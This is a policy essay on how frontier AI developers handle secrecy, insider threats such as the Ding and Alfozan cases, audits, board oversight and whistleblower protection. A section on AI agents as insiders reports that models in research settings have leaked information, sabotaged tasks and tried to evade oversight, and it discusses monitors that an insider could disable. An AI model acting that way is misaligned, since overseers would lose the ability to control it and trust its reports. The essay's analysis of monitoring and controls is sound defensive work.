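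The most worrying objection is that secrecy can hide danger. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public version didn't contradict the private one, but it conveyed less doubt.

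METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can't fully check either METR's review or its larger assessment of Anthropic's research speed. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would make the risks worse.

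The conflict between transparency and secrecy is sometimes smaller. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. One likely reason is that a company can describe an agent's misbehaviour without explaining how it trained the agent. It may be harder to explain why research has become faster without revealing algorithmic secrets.

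Delaney and Acharya want both more security against thieves and more disclosure to the government. These are compatible if the law distinguishes between whom a company must keep out and whom it must let in. A security duty should apply only to techniques that the developer chooses to keep secret, so that it stays free to publish. The law should also state that developers may not use secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence of danger from inspectors. Export controls or classification would take away that freedom to publish, so the government should have to show that a particular technique is dangerous before imposing either.

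## Whether insider threats can be detected

A register can tell a company which employees have access to an important technique, but most of them need that access for their work. To stop a disloyal employee, the company has to notice that somebody is misusing access they are meant to have. Its chances depend on what the person does:

| Act | Traces it leaves | What makes it hard to spot |
|---|---|---|
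| Theft of files | Downloads, uploads, photographs, removable drives | Copying can look like ordinary work |
| Leaking in conversation | Almost none | The secret leaves in somebody's memory |
| Carelessness | Open folders, exposed passwords, misdirected messages | Little, because nobody is hiding it |
| Sabotage | A change to code, data or settings | The change can pass for an honest mistake |

A program can search for folders that too many people can open, and this search doesn't require treating anyone as a suspect. Theft and sabotage are harder to detect because the culprit tries to look normal.

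### Ding, Li and Alfozan

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) states that he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founding another, and he told Google about neither.

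Google already had many of the usual defences. It logged file transfers, limited these files to employees whose work required them, and compared where people logged in with where they had scanned their badges. Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China to make it look as though he was in the office.

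The monitoring did catch a later upload, on December 2, 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only around December 29, 19 months after the first one. It had searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. By then he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and the FBI carried out its first search on January 6.

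In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. The remaining convictions establish theft but not that anybody used the designs. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports.

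xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. CCN's *Elon Musk* recounts xAI's allegation that he copied secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later. xAI says it found the copying by reviewing its logs about 17 days after it happened, two weeks after Li resigned.

A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that any secrets he held had been deleted. OpenAI says he never worked there, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month As Judge Throws*. The June 2026 dismissal of xAI's related suit concerned OpenAI's conduct, and neither decision found that Li had stolen anything.

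On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that the hardware sold for $24. OpenAI said it used AI to identify the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan as the likely culprit, and a newly installed camera then filmed him apparently checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

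OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card, and prosecutors first said the device was installed about September 28. They later reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. They said many included discussion of possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* puts the total at more than 160 hours and says that a routine check uncovered the device.

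Prosecutors also say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers portray him as an over-curious tinkerer. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment charges him only with intercepting oral communications, not with trade secret theft or espionage. He pleaded not guilty on November 6. By early December he was out on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

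### Thefts that nobody finds

We can't work out from these cases what share of insiders companies catch, because nobody can count those who were never caught. After Alfozan's arrest, a security consultant told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there". That may be right, but the consultant offered no data, and people who sell security assessments have a reason to assume the worst.

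The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy thieves. In the ruling reported by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still missed most of it for a year and a half, and a trained spy would presumably be harder to catch.

All three cases also involve copies or recordings, which leave evidence. None involves a researcher who memorised a short training recipe and described it to a new employer. None involves sabotage either, so they provide no evidence about how quickly a developer would notice that an engineer had altered its monitors.

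### The main methods and their blind spots

Vetting at the time of hiring can find a false identity, a criminal record or an undisclosed employer, but not a plan that the applicant hasn't yet made. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. Alfozan had been at OpenAI for about 14 months when the recorder turned up, and had spent five years at Meta before that. A check might have found that a Saudi venture capital firm listed him as a partner, but many honest engineers have outside investments and connections. Repeated checks, like those on people with security clearances, would help more.

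Access logs record who opened, copied or sent a file. They are most useful once the company has a reason to look at a particular person. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads from 2022 because it still had those logs at the end of 2023. If it had deleted logs after 12 months, it would have lost the record of the first seven months of the theft.

Behavioural analytics software is meant to supply that reason automatically. It learns what is normal for each employee and flags departures from it, such as an engineer who usually opens 20 documents a day and suddenly downloads 2,000. It is worse at detecting someone who steals slowly. According to the first indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 files over a year, and NDTV Profit says that a later indictment put the number at more than 1,000. That averages only about ten to 20 files a week, and Ding's job involved reading such material.

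A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve a risky action, such as exporting a sensitive file or changing a monitor. This prevents harm as well as detecting it. If five employees out of 5,000 are malicious and one of them needs a randomly chosen colleague's approval, the chance that the colleague is also malicious is four in 4,999, or less than 0.1 percent. The rule is more likely to fail because an honest colleague approves a request without looking carefully. For example, the intern who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favour.

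When an employee resigns, the company's exit procedures include closing their accounts, recovering their equipment and reviewing what they have recently copied. An immediate review of Li's logs might have found the alleged copying two weeks sooner. But an employee who plans to leave can copy everything before giving notice, so the company should also review the logs when it catches a smaller violation. Google had its best opportunity to find Ding's old uploads on December 8, 2023, when it questioned him about the new one, but it did not uncover them.

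Companies rely mainly on training to prevent leaks through conversation. According to the same Wall Street Journal story, OpenAI warns employees about offers of money, attempts at seduction and strangers who befriend them at playgrounds. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards and not to wear the company's logo outside the office. This training is cheap and sensible, but the story gives no evidence that it reduces leaks.

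A company may detect sabotage better by watching the system than by watching the people. If it regularly tests its monitors with examples of forbidden actions and checks that they raise an alarm, it can discover that a monitor has stopped working without knowing who changed it. The tests have to include the action that the saboteur set the monitor to ignore, so the engineers who maintain the monitors shouldn't choose or see all of the tests.

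### Detection in other fields

Of the common crimes with many documented cases, fraud by employees most resembles insider threats. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases in *Occupational Fraud 2024*. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, more than three times as many as the next most common method, and over half of the tips came from employees.

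These figures also leave out undetected frauds, and stolen money, unlike stolen knowledge, eventually leaves a gap in the accounts. Still, the figures suggest that colleagues notice things that software doesn't detect. A developer that wants tips needs a reporting channel that employees trust. Monitoring that frightens employees into silence could make detection worse.

Government agencies vet their staff much more thoroughly than AI companies do, but they have still missed insiders for years. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years.

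### Fifty false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom are malicious. Its software flags 90 percent of the malicious employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These rates are invented, and real software may do much worse.

- True alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
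- Chance that a flagged employee is malicious: 4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8 percent

About 11 of every 12 people the software flags are innocent. If only one employee is malicious, the chance that a flagged person is malicious falls to about 2 percent.

If the software reassessed employees every month, it would raise about 600 false alarms a year. If its errors were independent from month to month, an honest employee would have about an 11 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once during the year.

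The US National Research Council reached a similar result for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a test with an assumed accuracy. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 innocent people. A cutoff that failed only 39 innocent people would catch only two spies. Changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better test or additional evidence can reduce both.

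Additional evidence can help a great deal. Suppose human investigators review the roughly 54 alarms, clear 90 percent of the innocent employees and keep 90 percent of the malicious ones under suspicion. About five innocent people and four malicious ones remain, so a suspect is nearly as likely to be guilty as innocent. That is enough to justify a careful investigation, but not a dismissal.

Insider threats are also easier to detect when fewer people need to be monitored. Only a few dozen people may be able to alter the monitors on internal agents, and a check that wrongly flags 1 percent of people would average one false alarm every two rounds in a group of 50. Dividing secrets into compartments makes monitoring more practical because fewer people have access to each secret.

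### What a duty to detect could require

A law that punished developers whenever they failed to detect an insider threat would work badly. The regulator would learn only about thefts that were discovered, so a company that investigated thoroughly might look worse than one that never checked its logs. Developers would also have a reason to make their software flag more people, which would put more honest staff under suspicion.

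A duty to run a competent detection programme is easier to defend. It could require a developer to:

- log access to its most valuable techniques and safety-critical systems, and keep the records for at least two years
- review a person's earlier activity when they resign or when an unauthorised transfer comes to light
- require a second person's approval for changes to safety monitors
- have a human investigate before it disciplines anyone because of an automated alert
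- test the programme with simulated thefts and sabotage.

Ding's case supports the first two requirements quite directly, and all five would fit RAND's ISL3.

The simulations would give a regulator some idea of how well the programme works. If a developer caught 18 of 20 simulated thefts, its measured detection rate would be 90 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Real spies may also use methods that the testers didn't think of. A regulator could use poor results to demand improvements, but shouldn't treat a good score as a guarantee that the programme would catch real thefts.

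Any duty to detect insider threats would have little effect on secrets that insiders memorise or share in conversation. To protect those secrets, the law would have to rely on limiting who learns them.

### Privacy, nationality and lost talent

Detection software works better when it monitors more of what employees do, but employees have legitimate reasons to object. A record of everything a person opens, writes and says at work can reveal an illness, a job search or an attempt to organise a union. According to the complaint against Alfozan, some of the prompts about building a recorder came from a chatbot account linked to his wife. An employer would have to read the private accounts of its employees' families to catch such preparations in advance.

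American law lets employers monitor much of what happens on their own systems, within limits. New York requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law lets employees of larger companies ask what personal data the company holds about them. Federal labour law restricts surveillance of workers who are organising or discussing their working conditions. The European Union's data protection regulation requires monitoring to have a lawful basis and be proportionate, and restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. A new duty to monitor would need to fit with these rules, for example by covering only systems that hold important secrets.

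Monitoring can also expose employees who contact a regulator or an outside evaluator about a danger. A worried engineer who copies a safety report may look much like a thief to the monitoring software. Any rule requiring developers to detect insider threats should therefore keep investigators away from protected disclosures.

Nationality is an even more sensitive subject. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's leading AI talent, according to the Wall Street Journal story. Some Trump administration officials regard employing Chinese nationals as a security weakness. The concern has some basis, since foreign governments can threaten employees' relatives at home or appeal to patriotism, but this doesn't show that nationality is a useful way to pick suspects.

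Suppose, for example, that half of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, including four of the five malicious ones. A foreign national would then be four times as likely as a citizen to be malicious. But 2,496 of the 2,500 foreign nationals would be honest. If the company dismissed them all, it would lose half its workforce and still employ one malicious person.

The cases don't support a simple citizenship rule either. Ding and Alfozan were lawful permanent residents, whom American export rules generally treat like citizens, so a company that followed those rules could have given either of them access. Hanssen and Montes were citizens. The known cases may also be unrepresentative if investigators look harder at people from certain countries.

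A company that excluded people by nationality could break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law prohibits much discrimination by citizenship, with exceptions such as jobs that a law or government contract reserves for citizens. A vague duty to "manage insider risk" could lead companies to discriminate illegally as a shortcut. The law should instead base extra checks on what a person can access, and require the same checks for everyone with that access.

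Strict vetting can also drive away talented researchers. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities after the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It found widespread fear of investigation, which led many of the scientists to consider leaving the country. University researchers may respond differently from highly paid staff at AI companies, but the risk is similar. An excellent researcher who leaves for a foreign laboratory because of strict vetting takes everything they remember with them, without stealing anything.

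### AI systems as insiders

An AI agent inside a company can have the same access as an employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that insider-risk programmes should cover AI models. The memo, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, deals with government agencies and contractors, but its argument also applies to developers that run thousands of agents internally. Most current federal definitions of an insider refer to a "person" or to "personnel", so an agency could comply fully with its insider-risk rules without ever examining an AI system. The EU Code has closed this gap for its signatories by including AI systems in its definition.

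In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and tried to evade oversight. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that do this in artificial tests may not do it in ordinary use. They recommend testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if both testing and monitoring fail. An agency would also define in advance what behaviour makes a model lose its access.

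The memo calls the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable", which overstates the similarity. A company can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does without the same privacy concerns, and withdraw it immediately. But the threat of prison doesn't deter a model, and if one copy has a dangerous flaw, every other copy probably has it too. Five bad employees out of 5,000 is a manageable number to investigate, whereas 5,000 identical agents could all be bad or all be fine.

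False alarms remain a problem at this scale. Anthropic's monitors blocked only a tiny share of its agents' decisions, but that was still over 21,000 decisions. Human investigators could study only some of them closely, so the company has to rely on other AI systems to separate serious cases from mistakes. Those systems also need access to sensitive material, and an insider-risk programme would have to cover them.

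## Whether law can make internal governance effective

Discovering that a monitor has been disabled does little good unless someone with the power to act hears about it. A law can require a company to have a risk officer, an audit and a reporting channel, but the company can comply by appointing an officer nobody listens to, auditing trivial matters and setting up a channel nobody dares to use. Experience with similar rules in other industries is therefore at least as informative as the wording of the AI laws.

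| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing and justifying changes to a framework | The company quietly weakens its promises | California; New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 |
| Ban on false statements | The company describes checks it doesn't carry out | All three state laws |
| Named responsible officer | Nobody answers for a failure | ARI's proposal; the EU Code assigns similar responsibilities |
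| Internal audit | A check stops working and managers don't notice | The EU Code's model arrangement |
| Outside audit | The company overrates itself | Illinois from 2028 |
| Board committee | Executives overrule safety staff | OpenAI's agreements with two states; the voluntary White House accord |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers hide a problem | California; Illinois from 2027 |

### Notices of changes and false statements

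California lets a large developer change its framework at any time, but under the text in AGORA, the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A chief executive could therefore remove the risk officer's power to halt a launch on Monday, launch on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. The law sets no standard for the justification, so citing the need to stay competitive might be enough. Journalists and legislators can compare the two versions once the change is published, but earlier notice would let them object before it took effect.

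A company can also leave its strictest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. In a reply that thezvi reprints and summarises, Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If only the compliance framework is enforceable under SB 53, California can penalise Anthropic for breaking it but not for breaking the scaling policy alone.

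The ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk partly closes this gap, because it applies whatever document the statement appears in. So a company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it could be liable. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If executives say that monitors cover every internal agent, and don't know that an engineer has disabled a monitor, the exemption probably protects them. A vague claim such as "we use robust safeguards" is also hard to prove false.

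The fines are small. New York's original law allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. For Alder, the invented laboratory that earns $9 billion a year, $1 million is about an hour's revenue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. If a developer sells shares to the public, investors can also sue under securities law over misleading statements, for far larger sums.

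### How three developers changed their promises

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of abandoning or sidestepping safety promises over the past two years. It gives no examples, but the companies' own documents support much of the claim.

OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because it planned to handle persuasion through usage rules and its specification for model behaviour. Under the new version, OpenAI could also adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

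Google's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some precautions do little for society unless every developer takes them. The next month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of safety tests, for about three weeks. Google said the release was experimental.

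Anthropic's change went furthest. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. Thezvi calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, though it gives the chief executive, the board and others a chance to veto major advances in capability.

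All three companies gave competition as a reason for at least one change, which supports rules that bind every developer. But a law that prohibited changes to the frameworks would also have blocked additions such as harmful manipulation, which Google added later in 2025, and the regular risk reports introduced in Anthropic's version 3.0. ARI would allow changes above a federal minimum and require each framework to state the conditions for stopping development. If the adequacy of a safeguard were disputed, development or deployment would halt until the dispute was resolved.

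SB 53 would make a delay like Google's harder to defend. A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" includes making the model available to outsiders for use. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt. A company might claim this exemption for an "experimental" release, but its case would be weak if millions of ordinary users had access.

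Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks has already led to a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an argument that is easier for a company to make when it wrote the rule itself.

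### Officers and internal auditors

New York and Illinois ask large developers only for three contacts who can answer the government's questions, not for the kind of responsible officer that ARI proposes. A junior lawyer could serve as one of these contacts.

Research on banks suggests that a risk officer's position in the company matters. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management had fewer bad loans during the crisis and a lower risk of extreme losses. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful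 risk officers, so forcing a reckless company to appoint one might achieve less than these findings suggest.

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and it failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. An AI regulator could likewise know about an empty post and still let a launch go ahead, unless the law specified how it must respond.

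Requiring an officer's signature can give the officer a reason to ask questions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. None of the three state AI laws requires a personal certificate. An AI law could require the responsible officer to certify each year that the company had tested its monitors and that everyone named in the framework still held their role. Criminal penalties would make little sense until the law defined an adequate test.

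Internal auditors look for checks that have stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. Testing the models would not have revealed this, because the fault was in where the company had switched the filters on. An auditor could have found it by sending a forbidden test request through every route people used to reach the models.

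A company can easily weaken an internal audit by leaving contractors' tools out of the audit plan, or by having the auditor report to the executive who runs the systems under review. The EU Code addresses the second problem by requiring independent assurance to the board, but the American state laws do not require an internal audit.

### What outside auditors miss

Sarbanes-Oxley also provides evidence on audits. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and outside auditors to check the assessment at larger companies. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weaknesses at the time.

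A clean report is therefore fairly weak evidence that a company has no serious weakness. Suppose that 30 percent of companies have one, and that audits expose a third of those and never accuse a sound company. Among every 100 companies, 20 with a weakness and 70 without one would get a clean report. A company with a clean report would then have a 20/90, or about 22 percent, chance of having a weakness, compared with 30 percent before the audit. This calculation probably understates what audits achieve, because Rice and Weber studied only companies where weak controls had led to errors, which leaves out weaknesses that companies found and fixed early.

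*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates the value of having an outside auditor check a company's internal controls. Small companies exempt from this check saved about $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014, but some failed to disclose weaknesses and left them unfixed, which cost an estimated $719 million in future earnings. So an outside check can be worth its price even if it misses many weaknesses.

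These findings apply only partly to AI. Accountants work with established standards, thousands of companies to compare, and corrected accounts that eventually expose many errors. Auditors of frontier developers have none of these and would probably miss more errors at first. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a developer with $500 million of revenue can afford an audit.

METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example of outside scrutiny so far, and it began without a legal duty. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be very low but not negligible, and METR's review was published alongside it. In May, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report on automated research, and expected the company to revise its public text to match. Outside review can therefore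 change what a company writes, at least when the company wants the review.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new estimate, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

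Nobody could have reached that last finding from the published report, so it shows what an outside reader can add. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report and could not check whether the monitors worked as described. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The November review of automated research had better terms, because METR could disclose any redactions.

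A company's veto over publishing reviews matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether a harsher review was withheld. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring a developer to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, whatever the findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the White House accord's promise of independent audits more broadly. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and does not define what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might judge controls it had helped to design. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and a separate review of each auditor's work. Her company sells such audits and would benefit from these rules, but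 the gaps she describes are real.

Defenders of the accord can reply that formal standards would be premature. ARI, which wants much stricter regulation, agrees that no independent private market for such audits exists yet. If the government had insisted on accredited auditors in 2025, METR might not have qualified, and the public would know less about Anthropic. This is a good reason not to write technical methods into law, but lawmakers could still bar auditors from checking their own work, or require them to say what they were not allowed to see, without waiting for technical standards to mature.

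Financial ties also complicate evaluators' independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. The Illinois General Assembly's act bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer but doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free tokens would count.

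There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to a new system of pollution audits. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

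A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a company's internal controls, so the effect in AI might be smaller. Still, the experiment counts against Illinois's system, in which the developer picks and pays its auditor. ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private firms gradually. In the final phase, two firms would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The second firm would have less reason to please the developer, and officials could investigate where the two reports differed widely.

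### Board committees and OpenAI's agreements

A board committee is supposed to hear bad news that executives would prefer to ignore. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to set up risk committees. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found that establishing one did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a good committee keeps a bank at the level of risk its board wants, which isn't necessarily low. By that reasoning, if an AI developer's board is determined to beat its competitors, a risk committee may only help the company compete in a more orderly way.

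Two state attorneys general tried to change what the board wants. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI had begun as a charity, registered in Delaware and based in California, so both states could have challenged the change. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings issued a statement of no objection and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. The conditions included these:

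- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, and can go as far as stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings.
- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
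- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The conditions required no AI statute and applied without a compute or spending threshold. They address the missing risk officer better than any of the state AI laws do. A chief executive could still move the officer to another job, but the committee could stop the launch.

The committee can be weakened too. It depends on staff to report problems, and most of the nonprofit's directors could also sit on the corporation's board, since the conditions require only two who do not. The conditions refer to stopping releases, so the committee's power over internal use is less clear. The two states also could not easily do the same elsewhere, because they had leverage only over a charity that wanted to restructure.

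Ordinary corporate law reaches more developers. Directors of Delaware companies can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed the case, which settled for $237.5 million, to proceed. But a board can usually defeat such a claim by showing that it had a reporting system and made some effort to use it, even if its oversight was weak.

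### Employees who report danger

Audits and committees depend on employees who are willing to report problems. California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made the report every month, and show the reports every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

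The law also helps an employee prove retaliation. If they show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The whistleblower section of the Illinois act copies the anonymous channel but not this rule. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect people who report violations of the act in good faith. New York's amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

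California's AI whistleblower protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer may not qualify. The danger they report must also come from the developer's own models. If an engineer warned that several hundred people could open a folder of training methods, neither condition would clearly be met. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but giving that many people access to the folder isn't illegal.

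OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had warned the board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing algorithmic secrets, and that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason and accused him of leaking information.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would clearly cover a warning like his, and it would do more to protect algorithmic secrets than the other whistleblower provisions here. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire emerging AI technology. It would also cover reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. An employee would complain to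 the Department of Labor first and could go to court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where federal law often rewards people who report overcharging of the government, but only 14 percent in other industries.

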